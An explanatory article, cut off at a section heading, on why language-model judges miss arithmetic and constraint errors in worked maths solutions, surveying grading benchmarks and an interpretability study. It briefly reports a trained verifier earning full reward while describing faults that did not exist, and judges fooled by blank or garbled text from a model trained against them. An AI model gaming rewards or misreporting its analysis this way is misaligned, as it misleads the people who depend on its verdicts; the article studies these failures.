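# Why language-model judges miss arithmetic and constraint errors in worked solutions, and what recomputation changes

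## How a language model grades a worked solution

Language models now grade a great deal of mathematics. A model used this way is called a *judge*. It reads a problem and one or more *worked solutions*, which are answers that go step by step to a final result, and says whether a solution or a step is right, or which of several solutions is better. The solutions may come from students or from other language models. Judges are faster and cheaper than human markers, and they can comment on the reasoning as well as the result. But they also pass solutions that contain a wrong calculation or break a condition of the problem, even at a level of mathematics where the same models solve nearly every problem.

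### A problem about notebooks

A school has $500. It buys 17 calculators at $23 each and spends the rest on notebooks, which cost $4 each and come only in packs of 5. How many notebooks does it get?

The calculators cost 17 × 23 = 391 dollars, which leaves 109. A pack costs 20 dollars, so the school can afford 5 packs, with 9 dollars over, and it gets 25 notebooks. Four flawed solutions go like this:

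| Solution | Working | Final answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 × 23 = 371; 129 left; 6 packs | 30 | false product |
| B | 391 spent; 109 left; 109 ÷ 4 = 27.25 | 27 | no account of the packs |
| C | 23 spent; 477 left; 23 packs | 115 | $23 read as the price of all the calculators |
| D | 391 spent; 500 − 391 = 119; 5 packs | 25 | false subtraction, right answer |

Solution A contains an *arithmetic slip*, a written calculation whose stated result is false. The later steps follow correctly from the slip, since 500 − 371 is 129 and $129 buys 6 packs. B contains no false calculation, but it breaks a *condition*, a requirement that the problem sets, because nobody can buy 27 notebooks in packs of 5. C's arithmetic is also correct, but it starts from a misreading of the problem. D has a slip in the subtraction and still ends on the right number, because only whole packs count. Any leftover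 from $100 to $119 buys exactly 5 packs, so the $10 error doesn't change the answer.

### What a judge receives and what it returns

Every judge gets the problem, the solution and some instructions. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) prints one set of instructions for grading proofs. They tell the judge that another language model wrote the proof and that it may contain errors. The judge must return a whole number from 0 to 7, a detailed assessment and a list of specific faults.

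Some judges also receive a *reference answer*, either the known correct result or a full correct solution. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a reference solution with points attached to its steps, and the judge returns a score and its reasons. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "verification" for grading with a reference and studies judges that have none. A reference makes a large difference for arithmetic errors. A judge given the reference answer 25 can reject solution A from its last line, while a judge without it has to detect that 17 × 23 is not 371 or solve the problem itself.

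Xu and colleagues also define the usual forms of output. A judge can score a single solution, most simply as right or wrong. It can pick the better of two solutions, or return the number of the best one in a longer list.

Judges choosing between two solutions tend to favour one for its place in the prompt. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, therefore put each pair to the judge twice, in both orders, and keep the preference only if the two replies agree. Otherwise they pick the winner at random. In one of their examples, the problem is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different. One solution leaves out the rotations and gets 8, and the other multiplies by the 7 positions and gets 56. Five prompted judges compared the two, each on a different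 aspect such as logic or units. Four preferred the correct solution, and the one for units had no preference. Guan and Du argue that a judge could easily overlook the missing factor if it saw only the first solution, but that the omission is easy to notice next to a solution that includes the factor.

That seems plausible for slips as well, since the difference between 371 and 391 is hard to overlook when they are side by side. But a preference only ranks one solution against another, so a judge that has to choose between A and C will often choose one even though both are wrong.

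The most demanding output is the position of the first wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this task, with 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest error. The judge must return the number of that step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct. Zheng and colleagues ask for the earliest error because the status of later steps is debatable. In Solution A, for example, the equation "500 − 371 = 129" is true but uses an incorrect quantity, so careful markers could disagree about whether the step is wrong.

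In other designs, the judge gives more labels. The verifier in *LeanPRM* (2026) marks every numbered step correct or incorrect and then gives the whole proof a verdict. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge works through a list of expected steps and known pitfalls, noting whether each appears in the solution and at which step.

### Where the verdicts go

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe MathArena, a platform that compares models on mathematics and uses a judge to score two of its three current test sets. For proofs from the 2026 US olympiad, they used a jury of three models, which had a marking scheme and could run code. They took the lowest of the three scores because judges tend to be too generous, then checked every solution by hand. Claude Opus 4.6's solutions received 47.0% from the human graders, 46.4% from the jury,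 and 66.1% from one jury member, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on its own.

Judges are also used in best-of-n selection, where a model writes several solutions to the same problem and a judge chooses one. Guan and Du sample eight solutions and run a knockout tournament, which takes seven matches. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) instead trains small models to read all the candidates together and return the number of the best one.

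Judges also supply rewards in training. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a verifier that reads a problem, a proof and a marking scheme and gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors and 0 for a fatal flaw. They then trained a second model to write proofs, using that score as its reward. A missed error does more harm here than in a benchmark, because training rewards the second model for the error and makes it more likely to repeat it.

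Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) found that 16% of US teachers used AI tools to grade, one of the least common uses in the survey. University trials have mostly kept a person in charge. Sapkota (2026) tested six model configurations on a discrete mathematics exam in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* and recommends them as assistants whose marks a teacher can audit. In the system described in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026), a human grade always overrides the model's.

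Studies differ on how well model marks agree with human ones. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, report strong agreement with teaching assistants on calculus quizzes at UC Irvine. Mao and colleagues report much less encouraging results from comparing four judges with expert markers on 224 real answers from high-school exams. The best judge on this measure, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was at least two points off on 26.3% of the answers. A second human marker, on a sample of 50, was never that far off. When another judge, Gemini 3 Pro, disagreed seriously with the experts, it was most often because it gave undeserved partial credit after a calculation error. However, *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) traces a noticeable part of the gap between model and human marks to inconsistent human marking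 and misclicks.

### Misses, false alarms and the F1 score

A judge can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is accepting an erroneous step or solution, such as solution A. A *false alarm* is rejecting a correct one, as when the judge fails the correct working, perhaps because $9 is left unspent.

*Localisation* means naming the first wrong step, not just saying that some step is wrong. A judge that rejects A but attributes the error to the subtraction has the right verdict for the wrong reason. Shao and colleagues found a version of this problem when training a verifier, which could earn full reward by predicting the right score for a flawed proof while describing faults that did not exist. They trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real and added its rating to the reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85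 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same, so the problem could not have been detected from the scores alone.

Work on step-level errors usually reports a single number, the F1 score. Zheng and colleagues compute it from two accuracies. Call E the share of erroneous solutions for which the judge names the first wrong step, and C the share of correct solutions that it clears. F1 is their harmonic mean:

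F1 = 2 × E × C ÷ (E + C)

(Elsewhere in statistics the same name usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is a different quantity.)

Suppose a judge grades ten flawed solutions and ten correct ones. It misses four of the flawed ones by accepting them. It rejects the other six but correctly names the faulty step in only five, so E, its accuracy on flawed solutions, is 50%. It accepts nine of the correct solutions and raises a false alarm on the tenth, so C, its accuracy on correct solutions, is 90%. F1, the harmonic mean of E and C, is then 2 × 50 × 90 ÷ 140, or about 64.

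F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of the two accuracies. A judge that passes everything would be right about half of those twenty solutions, but its F1 would be 0. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct came close to this on the grade-school problems in ProcessBench. It passed 100% of the correct solutions but found the error in only 15.5% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 26.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the opposite problem. It found 44.4% of the errors but passed only 6.2% of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 10.9.

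F1 doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept flawed solutions or reject correct ones. An F1 of 60 can come from an E of 45% and a C of 90%, or the reverse. The first judge would let most errors into a training set, and the second would fail more than half of the pupils who had done everything right. E also combines two failures, since rejecting a flawed solution but pointing to the wrong step lowers it as much as accepting the solution. The separate accuracies are useful wherever a paper gives them.

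### Prompted judges, process reward models and answer comparison

The judges described so far are mostly *prompted judges*, general language models that follow written instructions and can reason at length before giving a verdict. A *process reward model* is trained to score each step of a solution. It typically outputs a number or a label for each step, with no explanation. To locate an error from the numbers, the user sets a threshold and takes the earliest step that scores below it.

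How well a model grades steps depends heavily on where its training labels come from. People labeled the steps in the PRM800K data set. Math-Shepherd uses a cheaper method, which scores each step by estimating how often solutions that continue from it reach the correct final answer. Zheng and colleagues doubt these labels because models often reach correct answers through wrong steps. In Solution D, for example, every competent continuation from "119 left" arrives at 25, so the false subtraction would earn a good label.

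The two kinds overlap. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) lists both process reward models and trained verifiers that generate their judgements as text. Although "PRM" stands for process reward model, the verifier in *LeanPRM* writes out its reasoning before it labels the steps.

A program can grade a solution without a language model by comparing the final answer with a reference answer, but it does not look at the steps. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use such a program in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* because language-model judges can accept invalid answers. The program takes the answer from the box at the end of the solution, parses it and uses computer algebra to test whether it equals the reference.

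When such a program accepts an answer, the answer is almost certainly right, but the program may reject a correct answer because of how it is written. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular programs of this kind. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. The rules may not recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same, or 0.5π and 90°. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) shows a correct list of ten integers that fails because the solution puts them in two boxes instead of one.

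A common remedy is to let a language model do part of the comparison. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) grades mathematics with a program first, and a judge is used only where the reference answer is a description in words that no program can match. MathArena's symbolic parser had needed more and more manual repair as the problems got harder, and in August 2026 Dekoninck and colleagues replaced it with a judge that compares the final answer with the reference. On all earlier editions of the relevant test set, the judge agreed with the true label for 99.65% of responses.

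Huang and colleagues had found that models in this role could be fooled by blank characters or garbled text when another model was training against them. I do not think the two results conflict.

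## How often judges miss errors, and which errors they miss

Language models used to be better at repairing mistakes than at finding them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. The models of the time struggled to locate reasoning errors, even when the mistakes were objective and unambiguous. But when the researchers gave a model the location of the mistake and let it go back to that point, its results improved across all five of their reasoning tasks. Such a model could probably have corrected 17 × 23 = 371 in solution A if somebody had pointed to it, but might well have missed the error otherwise.

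### ProcessBench

To measure how often judges find errors, researchers need solutions in which the first wrong step is known. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues took grade-school word problems from GSM8K and harder problems, up to competition and olympiad level, from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, so the errors are ones that models make by themselves. Three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics labeled each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions that three annotators labeled the same way, discarding about 30%.

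Expert annotators also found it hard to identify errors. Even with the reference solutions, the first three annotators initially agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions kept in the set, compared with 80.1% of the correct ones. Some labels are probably wrong, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so a judge's score on the hardest problems partly measures agreement with debatable labels.

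For each collection, they chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Many of the right answers turned out to rest on flawed working:

| Collection | Solutions | Right answers with a flawed step | GPT-4o: errors located / correct solutions cleared | o1-mini: errors located / correct solutions cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 3.5% | 70.0% / 91.2% | 88.9% / 97.9% |
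| MATH | 1,000 | 18.8% | 54.4% / 76.6% | 83.5% / 95.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 32.2% | 45.8% / 58.4% | 80.2% / 95.6% |
| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 51.8% | 45.2% / 65.6% | 74.8% / 91.7% |

Cases like solution D, with its false subtraction and correct total, are therefore rare in grade-school problems and very common in olympiad ones. They make false alarms harder to count, because a judge that rejects a right answer may have found a real error. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a step checker in the style of ProcessBench flagged 53.0% of 117 correct solutions to hard science problems for local slips. The study had classed these solutions as honest, meaning only that they took no illegitimate shortcut, so some of the flagged slips may have been real.

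The two judges in the table are OpenAI models from 2024. GPT-4o answered more or less directly, while o1-mini reasoned at length first, and their results differ widely. On Omni-MATH, GPT-4o failed to locate more than half of the errors and also rejected about a third of the correct solutions, so leniency does not explain its misses.

ProcessBench can't show how many of the missed errors were arithmetic slips. Its annotators looked for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing conditions, but Zheng and colleagues did not ask them to record the type of each error because they thought the categories were too hard to apply.

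### Scores since 2024

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the same test for several newer models, with "thinking" (a long stretch of reasoning before the reply) off and on. The table shows average F1 scores and includes the two 2024 models from Zheng and colleagues for comparison.

| Judge | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 61.9 | – |
| o1-mini (2024) | – | 87.9 |
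| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 84.4 |

Thinking helps the small models most. Qwen3-4B gains almost 20 points, which puts it well above GPT-4o, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gains only one point.

Surprisingly, none of the newer models reaches the score of o1-mini, which is much weaker at solving problems. This is poor evidence that judges have got worse, because the two groups of scores come from different experiments, and small changes in procedure can affect scores a lot. When Zheng and colleagues had the open model QwQ-32B-Preview judge each GSM8K solution eight times and took the majority verdict, its F1 was 88.0. With a single deterministic reply per solution, the same model scored 70.9.

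F1 also penalises a judge for objecting to a step that the annotators accepted. GPT-5.5 seems to do this often. On Sun and colleagues' own benchmark, it named a step before the first labelled error in 41.7% of flawed solutions, far more often than the other general models did. Some of those objections may be pedantic and others right, but both kinds lower the score.

Process reward models have improved more clearly. Zheng and colleagues measured a score of 31.5 for Math-Shepherd, an early one, and Sun and colleagues measured 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Much smaller models now come fairly close. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the later steps and its own earlier verdicts before it labels a step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.8 for a 4-billion-parameter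 model trained with only a fifth of the human step labels in PRM800K, plus a larger number of labels for whole solutions, which are easier to collect.

The 14-billion-parameter GPRM model located 72.5% of the errors in Omni-MATH but only 62.3% of those in GSM8K, a difference the averages hide. GPT-4o and o1-mini, like most prompted judges, did much better on GSM8K's grade-school problems than on Omni-MATH. Evidently, a trained step scorer doesn't always find errors more easily in easier problems.

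### Misses by type of error

LSR-Ben, the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, does record the type of each error. It has 3,595 solutions, written by 15 models, to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning, such as deduction and analogy. Annotators marked the first wrong step and put the error into one of these classes:

- *Computational*: a miscalculation.
- *Knowledge*: a false belief brought in from outside the problem, such as a wrong law of chemistry.
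- *Factual*: a contradiction of the problem's own text. If the problem places John in New York and the solution puts him in London, the error is factual.
- *Logical*: a conclusion that doesn't follow from the available information.
- *Other*.

In the notebook problem, the false product in solution A would be computational and the misread price in C factual.

Sun and colleagues measure two kinds of judge error on flawed solutions. The *early-flag rate*, which they call the false positive rate, is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge flags a step before the first true error. The *miss rate*, which they call the false negative rate, is the share in which the judge accepts the step containing that error, whether it then flags a later step or none at all. In the remaining cases the judge names the right step. GPT-5.5, for example, flagged too early in 41.7% of flawed solutions, missed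 the error in 18.1%, and named the right step in 40.2%.

The miss rates below are for the four best general models and the average of the four best process reward models, all with thinking off where a model has that setting. The case counts are approximate, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Error type | Cases | Kimi-K2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Average of these four | Average of process reward models |
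|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | 148 | 54.7% | 18.9% | 43.2% | 28.4% | 36.3% | 54.7% |
| Knowledge | 207 | 36.2% | 30.9% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 28.9% | 67.2% |
| Factual | 166 | 33.7% | 23.5% | 10.8% | 20.5% | 22.1% | 51.2% |
| Logical | 1,162 | 33.1% | 28.1% | 16.5% | 22.8% | 25.1% | 50.5% |
| Other | 81 | 44.4% | 45.7% | 16.2% | 26.2% | 33.1% | 46.8% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that general models tend to do worst on computational errors. The models' average miss rate for these errors was 7 percentage points higher than for knowledge errors and 11 points higher than for logical errors, but two models account for the gap. GPT-5.5 missed 43.2% of computational errors and no more than 16.5% of any other type, and Kimi-K2 also did worst on computational errors by a wide margin. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed knowledge errors slightly more often than computational ones, and DeepSeek-V3.2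 missed computational errors less often than any other type.

With 148 cases, chance alone could move a single miss rate by 6 to 8 points in either direction. That could explain the small differences in Gemini's results, but it is far too little to explain the gap in GPT-5.5's.

The cases are also unevenly spread across subjects. About 86 are in chemistry, 33 in physics, 14 in inductive reasoning, 9 in biology and 6 in computer science, and the other four kinds of logical reasoning have none. The computational figures therefore mostly reflect chemistry. All four general models located errors less often in chemistry than in physics (GPT-5.5 located 30.8% in chemistry and 41.3% in physics), but the data can't show whether the calculations or the chemistry made the chemistry solutions harder to mark.

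Thinking might also change which errors judges miss, since extra working could plausibly fix a weakness in arithmetic. It raised GPT-5.5's F1 from 43.7 to 52.1 in chemistry and from 52.7 to 67.2 in physics, but Sun and colleagues break down their results by error type only with thinking off.

The early-flag rates may also be inflated, because the judges were told that steps are indexed from 0, but the first step is labeled 1. A judge that followed the instructions instead of the labels would give a number one lower than the label of the step it had identified, and a correct finding would count as an early flag. This mismatch would not create misses.

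The process reward models missed errors about twice as often as the general models (52.7% against 26.6%) and flagged an error too early somewhat less often (22.7% against 28.6%). They did worst on knowledge errors, which is unsurprising because they were trained mostly on mathematics. But they also missed 41.9% to 67.6% of computational errors, so that training did not make them reliable at checking calculations in other subjects.

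### Planting a wrong step in a correct solution

Naturally occurring errors are realistic, but the labels depend on human judgement. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, planted the errors themselves. They started from 450 solutions in PRM800K with at least five steps, all of which human labellers had approved. The median solution had 13 steps. In each, a language model rewrote one step from the middle so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed from what came before. (Another part of the benchmark deletes steps instead.)

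The judges were given two tasks. In the single-step task, they read the solution up to and including one step and judged whether that step followed. In the whole-solution task, they read the full solution and returned the position of the first faulty step, or −1 if they found none. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the original solutions to count false alarms.

| Judge | Altered steps rejected | Correct steps rejected | Altered step located exactly | Flawless solutions flagged |
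|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most errors, but it also rejected nearly 30% of the correct steps. On the whole-solution task, the judges reported an error somewhere in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of the solutions without errors. An error report from GPT-4.1 on a whole solution was therefore only weak evidence that something was wrong with it.

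When the judges named the wrong step, they tended to name one too early, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps on average. Mittal and Arike suggest that a judge stops at the first step that looks suspicious, before reaching the real error. Still, when a judge reported an error in an altered solution, the step it named was within two steps of the real error 76% to 81% of the time. That is accurate enough to guide a human marker, but not to deduct marks automatically.

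In the single-step task, o4-mini caught changed numbers about as often as changed operators. It rejected 93.1% of the steps in which only numbers had changed and 94.9% of those with a changed operator, such as a plus turned into a minus. It did worst on moderate rewordings, at 81.1%, though there were only 37 of these. The steps it missed had fewer mathematical symbols and more procedural words, such as "let" and "substitute".

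However, these changed numbers often leave the arithmetic correct. One example in the paper changes "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is also true. The equivalent in the notebook problem would be to replace 17 × 23 = 391 with 17 × 22 = 374. Recalculating the product wouldn't reveal the error, so the judge has to notice that the price has changed from $23 to $22. The high detection rates therefore show that these judges could compare a step with its context when they were pointed at it, but don't show how well they check multiplication.

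More than 98% of the altered steps were caught by at least one of the three judges. A panel that rejected a step whenever any judge objected would miss few errors, but it would also reject every correct step that any of the three wrongly flagged.

### How false alarms add up over a solution

A false-alarm rate of 10.4% may seem tolerable for a single step. But a solution passes only if all its steps pass, so a judge that checks them one at a time has a new chance to go wrong at each. If the false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in a flawless solution of 13 steps would be

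1 − (1 − 0.104)¹³ = 1 − 0.24 = 0.76

or about 76%. With GPT-4.1's rate of 11.4% a step it would be 79%, and with DeepSeek-V3.1's 29.6% it would be 99%.

The measured false-alarm rates for whole solutions are much lower than the per-step rates would produce if false alarms were independent. o4-mini flagged 40.4% of the flawless solutions, which matches independent false alarms at about 4% a step, not 10.4%. Solution length doesn't explain the gap, since at 10.4% a step even the shortest solutions in the set, with 8 steps, would be flagged 58% of the time.

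This is probably partly because the alarms are not independent. A solution with unusual notation or large jumps in the algebra may draw several objections, while a plainer one draws none. Several objections to the same solution count as one flagged solution.

The tasks also differ. In the single-step task, the judge couldn't see the later steps, which often make a terse step clear. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' process reward model placed the first error at the wrong step in 37.6% of cases when it couldn't read the later steps, and in 15.7% when it could. Mittal and Arike also measured the single-step rate only on steps from the middle of each solution, while a whole solution includes opening and closing steps, which may attract fewer objections.

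So 76% is a better guide to a system that sends each step to a judge separately and rejects the solution at the first objection. It is not a forecast for a judge that reads the whole solution at once. For the longest solutions in the set, which have 30 steps, the same calculation gives 96%.

### Tests of newer judges

The three judges in C2-Faith are models from 2025, and those that Tyen and colleagues tested are older, so their exact rates shouldn't be applied to models from late 2026. More recent tests exist, but they mostly cover related tasks.

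Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the gap between the smaller and frontier models came from missed errors. On average, the smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often, while the rates at which the two groups rejected correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

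The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. A prompt requiring strict step-by-step checking brought misses close to zero for most judges, but it also made them reject so many correct proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3 points. A miss rate for GPT-5.2 as a judge is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

Naik and colleagues also searched for prompts that would help the smaller GPT-OSS-120B find specific errors. Across twelve prompts, the model correctly identified 137 of 140 errors at least once, but the strictest prompt alone found only 108. Whether the model found an error therefore depended on what it was told to look for. Several prompts also raised false alarms on many correct proofs, up to 37.3% of them, so the final system takes twelve votes and accepts a proof if at least eight are favourable.

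Judges of final answers also lean towards acceptance. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60% to 65% of the three best small judges' mistakes were acceptances of wrong answers. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted about 4% of responses even with the reference answer, including some that broke off before giving a final answer. Locating the error is still difficult with a full reference solution, according to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025).

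*Cliff* (2026) reports the most encouraging result on locating errors. It compares the first wrong step identified by a judge with the one identified by human experts. The strongest judge agreed closely with the experts, and the much smaller Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B also did well. The comparison covers only incorrect solutions, so it leaves out false alarms, which were very common in C2-Faith.

*CatchBench* (2026) asks judges to name the decisive mistake in the record of a failed run by an AI agent. GPT-5.5 got it right in 45.2% of the runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed it in about half. This is a reason not to assume that the newest models locate errors reliably. However, it is weak evidence of how well they would check arithmetic in a worked solution, because an agent's log is a very different kind of text and each step was cut off at 1,500 characters.

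### One changed number in a long solution

The test that most closely imitates an arithmetic slip uses open models from 2025 and 2026. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) examines a published metric that counts a right answer only if a judge also approves the reasoning. A program made small edits to 720 solutions to competition and school-exam problems, all with correct answers. One type of edit changed a single number around the middle of the solution to a similar one, for example by adding one or swapping two digits. It never changed a number that appeared in the problem or the final answer.

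Each judge marked every version three times, and the majority decided. The judges accepted these shares:

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution had no measurable effect on any of the three judges, although their instructions were to look for calculation errors even when the final answer was right. The two larger judges rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, but were more lenient when the same wrong value ran through the whole text, so that the working and the answer agreed. R1-distill, the small model that the metric prescribes, accepted most of the wrong answers in both cases.

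Some of these acceptances are defensible. The program changed each number in only one place, so the later steps still used the correct value, and a tolerant marker might treat the edit as a typing error. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether the rest of the solution depended on each changed number. The solutions were also long records of a model's thinking, with a median length of at least 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on four of the five problem sets. Such records can contain false starts that the model later corrects. Gan and colleagues criticise the usual practice of labelling only up to the first error, because a later step may repair the mistake.

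The judges also accepted edited solutions about as often as the originals on the Portuguese school exams, where the solutions were much shorter (a median of 3,700 tokens), so length does not fully explain the misses. o4-mini had caught 93.1% of the changed numbers in C2-Faith, but there it had to judge one particular step, whereas here the judges had to find the changed number themselves in a solution with a correct answer.

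## Why a model that can do the sum fails to check it

A model that answers 391 when asked for 17 × 23 may still accept 371 in a worked solution. To find out why, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of four small models in *The Validation Gap*. They found that the models mainly checked whether the numbers in the text agreed with one another. The models also worked out the correct result, but too late to use it in that check.

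### Layers, attention heads and patching

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token of the text, called the internal state at that position. The state passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one of the four models, has 28 layers and 1,536 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's state to predict the next token.

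Each layer contains several *attention heads*. A head gives every earlier token a score and brings in information mainly from the tokens with high scores. This is the only way for information to move from one token to another. But a head in layer 12 can use only what the layers below it have produced, so it can't use a result the model computes in layer 22, even if that result was computed at a much earlier token.

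Attention scores show where a head gets its information, but not whether the head affects the output. *Activation patching* tests this directly. Researchers run the model on two nearly identical texts, such as a flawed solution that it rejects and a correct one that it accepts. They then run the correct solution again, but replace one component's output with its output from the flawed solution. If the model becomes more likely to reject the correct solution, that component influences the verdict.

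Repeating this for every connection in a model takes a lot of computing, so Bertolazzi and colleagues used an approximation:

effect ≈ (output on flawed text − output on correct text) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the model's preference for "invalid" over "valid" changes with the component's output. One backward pass gives the slopes for all the components.

### Single-digit sums with one error

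Every test problem involves adding two single-digit numbers to get a two-digit result. In a typical one, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution gives 5 + 8 = 13 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples. The text ends with "The above reasoning is", so the model must give its verdict as the next word, without writing out any working.

Bertolazzi and colleagues wrote eight templates with different wording and had a program fill in the names, objects and numbers. For each template and type of error, they made 6,000 pairs of a flawed and a correct solution. The flawed solution had a wrong number between 10 and 19, either in the calculation ("5 + 8 = 16", then 13 apples) or in the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13", then 16 apples).

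The table shows the share of pairs in which a model rejected the flawed solution and accepted the correct one. A model that always answers "valid" would score 0%, and one that guesses at random would score 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Wrong calculation only | Wrong final answer only | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
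| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 3.8 billion | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

When the error was in only one place, three of the models did well and Qwen-2.5-1.5B did moderately well. For each template, Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the smallest set of connections, or *circuit*, that reproduced the model's preference almost exactly. These circuits had between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. In each model, the circuits for the two types of error overlapped heavily, and the larger one contained at least 75% of the smaller one's connections.

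This overlap makes sense if the models use one check for both errors: whether the number after the equals sign matches the number in the last sentence. The attention scores also support this explanation. Qwen-2.5-1.5B splits 13 into two tokens, "1" and "3". In one of its layer 12 heads, the score between the first digits of the two numbers was always high, as expected from a matching test, since every number from 10 to 19 begins with 1. The score between the second digits was high only when those digits matched.

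Bertolazzi and colleagues call these *consistency heads* and found several in every model they tested. They also found heads that give high scores to digits that differ, but neither kind checks whether 5 + 8 is 13.

### The same wrong number in both places

If the models rely on such a check, they should miss a *consistent error*, a mistake whose wrong result is repeated in later steps. For example, in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the sum is wrong but both results are 16, and the consistency head in Qwen-2.5-1.5B showed the same pattern as for a correct solution.

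The models did badly on these errors, as the last column of the table shows. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been almost perfect, fell to 3.4%. Yet all four models gave the right number every time when the text stopped at the equals sign and they had to supply the result.

To test whether the heads were responsible, Bertolazzi and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on consistent errors and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads. They took the new patterns from solutions with an error only in the calculation, an error the model could detect. The model's score rose sharply, and similar changes raised the scores of the other three models. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen heads.

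This is good evidence that the heads can control the verdict. But the researchers also multiplied the new patterns by more than three, making them stronger than anything the heads can produce by themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the heads contribute in normal use.

In the notebook problem, solution A contains a consistent error, since its later steps all follow from the false 371. If a later step had given the school's spending as $391, a judge could have noticed the mismatch without doing any arithmetic, but no two numbers in the text conflict. The false product also passes quick checks of its last digit and rough size, since it ends in 1, as the product of 17 and 23 must, and is only about 5% too low.

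Solution D's error is consistent as well, and because its final answer is right, even a reference answer would not expose the slip.

Research on errors inside models sometimes leaves out the text that follows an error. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) cuts each solution off after the first wrong step, because later steps may be correct calculations from a wrong number. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the later steps that would be consistent with the error.

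### The correct result comes too late

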